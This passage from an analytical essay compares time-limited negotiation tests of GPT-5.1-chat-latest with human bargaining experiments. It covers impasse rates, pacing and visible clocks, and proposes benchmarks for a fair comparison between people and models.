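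Some cases vary the opponent's urgency to test how the model adapts to time pressure. Urgency is a hidden number in the simulation, so these cases measure whether the model can recognise a hurried opponent, not whether it can keep track of its own time.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the deal rate by the share of the available gain that the model gets when it agrees. A model that closes 60 percent of possible deals and takes half the gain in each scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same as a model that closes every possible deal and takes 30 percent of the gain. Reporting the two factors separately shows whether a model should concede more or less. The test also includes cases in which no price suits both sides, where an impasse is the correct result and a deal counts as an error.

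For comparison, Zhang and colleagues calculate the best strategy against the simulated opponent. They say this is "not a claim of human-optimal negotiation". A model could come close to that strategy and still bargain badly with people, who may refuse a small gain because they find it insulting.

### A comparison that fails

In the Turkish experiment, 31.4 percent of pairs with 90 seconds failed to agree. GPT-5.1-chat-latest had 240 to 360 seconds and failed to agree in 96 percent of its job negotiations without a countdown and 68 percent with one. The two experiments differed in almost everything that affects an impasse rate, so these figures don't show that the model is worse than people at reaching agreement.

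| | Turkish students | GPT-5.1-chat-latest |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Divide one budget | Settle seven issues |
| Payoff without a deal | Nothing | 4,500 points each |
| Stakes | Real money | Points in the instructions |
| Who may make an offer | Either side, at any time | The two sides in turn |
| Pace | A proposal about every 16 seconds | A message about every 45 seconds |
| Moves per negotiation | 5.2 proposals | 6.7 messages |
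| Pairing | 140 different people | Copies of one model |

The longer limit did not give the model many more chances to agree. Its messages took so long that the number exchanged by a pair was only slightly higher than the number of proposals the students made.

The pacing rule can reverse the result. When Sehgal and colleagues stopped deducting speaking time, the same model failed in only 17 percent of negotiations with 60 seconds and no countdown, so it did better than the students despite having less time. Only the number of seconds deducted for each message had changed, not the model's bargaining skill.

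Because the outside options differed, the two copies of the model lost about 54 percent of what their last offers were worth when they reached an impasse, while the students lost everything. A model was right to refuse an offer worth 4,000 points, but a student who wanted only money had no reason to refuse any final offer.

Some differences made agreement harder for the students. Their quiz had given them rival claims to the budget, whereas the job negotiation contained trades that benefited both sides. We can't correct the comparison between people and models for the combined effect of these differences, because no experiment has measured each effect in both.

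### Who could see the time

Roth's players and those in the reverse ultimatum game had a running clock on their screens. Carnevale and Lawler's negotiators had a five-minute limit and got a reminder every minute, so they didn't need to keep track of the time themselves. These experiments correspond to the condition in which models are shown the time left.

The instructions for Heddaya and colleagues' house sale give the 15-minute limit without mentioning a clock. But people took part on their own computers, which normally display the time, so they could check it whenever they wanted, unlike Sehgal and colleagues' models, which had no clock.

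None of these four experiments tried to keep people from knowing how much time had passed, so none is comparable to the tests of models without a countdown. If the Turkish students could also see the time left, their result is better compared with the 68 percent figure for models with a countdown, and there is no human result to compare with the 96 percent figure for models without one.

To get that result, researchers would have to state the limit once, hide every clock and collect phones and watches. People would still have some sense of how long they had been talking, but the comparison is meant to test whether they can use that sense to settle in time.

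### What a fair test must hold equal

The simplest fair test would give people and models the same job negotiation, with and without a visible clock. Sehgal and colleagues adapted the negotiation from a case that business teachers already use, so people could play it with few changes. Both groups should receive the same points, outside options and instructions. If a human buyer has a target of 220,000 dollars and a model buyer has a target of 225,000, their tasks are slightly different.

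Stakes are harder to match because points have no value for a model outside the task. Researchers could pay people according to their points, then repeat the test at a higher rate. If the human results barely changed, as in the Taiwanese ten-second games when the money was multiplied by five, the difference in stakes would be less of a worry.

When comparing language models with people, the time assigned to each message needs the most care. Spoken turns in the house sale lasted about 12.5 seconds on average. At 150 words a minute, GPT-5.1-chat-latest's average message of 93 words took 37 seconds. A fair test could apply the same speaking rate to every negotiator and also count the time each side takes to think, type or produce a reply. It should let message length vary, because sending shorter messages is one way to adapt to a deadline.

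People and language models should also bargain under a limit on the number of messages, with no clock, so that researchers don't mistake poor negotiating for poor timing.

A comparison should pair people with people, models with models, and people with models, because copies of one model may share habits that help or hurt them when they bargain with each other. Seventy human pairs show how 140 different people behave, while 300 negotiations between copies of one model show how only that model behaves. More runs make the estimate for that model more precise but provide little evidence about other models.

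A model's experience should also match that of the people it is compared with. A model normally starts each negotiation with no memory of the last one, so its results should be compared with people's first attempts. To compare it with people who have played 25 or 120 games, researchers would have to give it the records of earlier games.

### Which human findings make usable benchmarks

Because human impasse rates vary so much between tasks, patterns within an experiment make better benchmarks than any single rate. Matching a human pattern is not necessarily desirable, though, since a model that bargained exactly like the Turkish students would fail to reach a deal in nearly a third of its 90-second negotiations.

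The first human result that researchers can compare with models is the timing of agreement. Of the Turkish pairs that had no deal with a tenth of the time left, 90 percent settled under the ten-minute limit (35 of 39) and 61 percent under the 90-second limit (35 of 57). Researchers could calculate the same figures for models, but the last tenth of a 240-second limit is 24 seconds, which is too short for an average message from GPT-5.1-chat-latest. They should therefore also record how many messages a pair still has time to send.

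A second benchmark is how quickly impasses increase as the time limit shrinks. Testing several limits would show how much time people and models each need to keep impasses below a threshold such as 25 percent. Without speaking time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest needed between 30 and 60 seconds with no countdown and between 15 and 30 seconds with one. The human figures would have to come from the same task, because in some tasks, such as the reverse ultimatum game, cutting the limit to a third can make almost no difference.

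Concessions over time provide a third benchmark. Turkish pairs given 90 seconds still had at least 90 percent of their original gap halfway through, whether or not they later agreed. In a negotiation with seven issues, researchers could track how many points each side would get from its own proposals. If Ann's first proposal is worth 15,000 points to her and her last is worth 11,000, she has conceded 4,000. Plotting these concessions against the share of time used, including for pairs that did not agree, would show whether models also concede mostly near the end.
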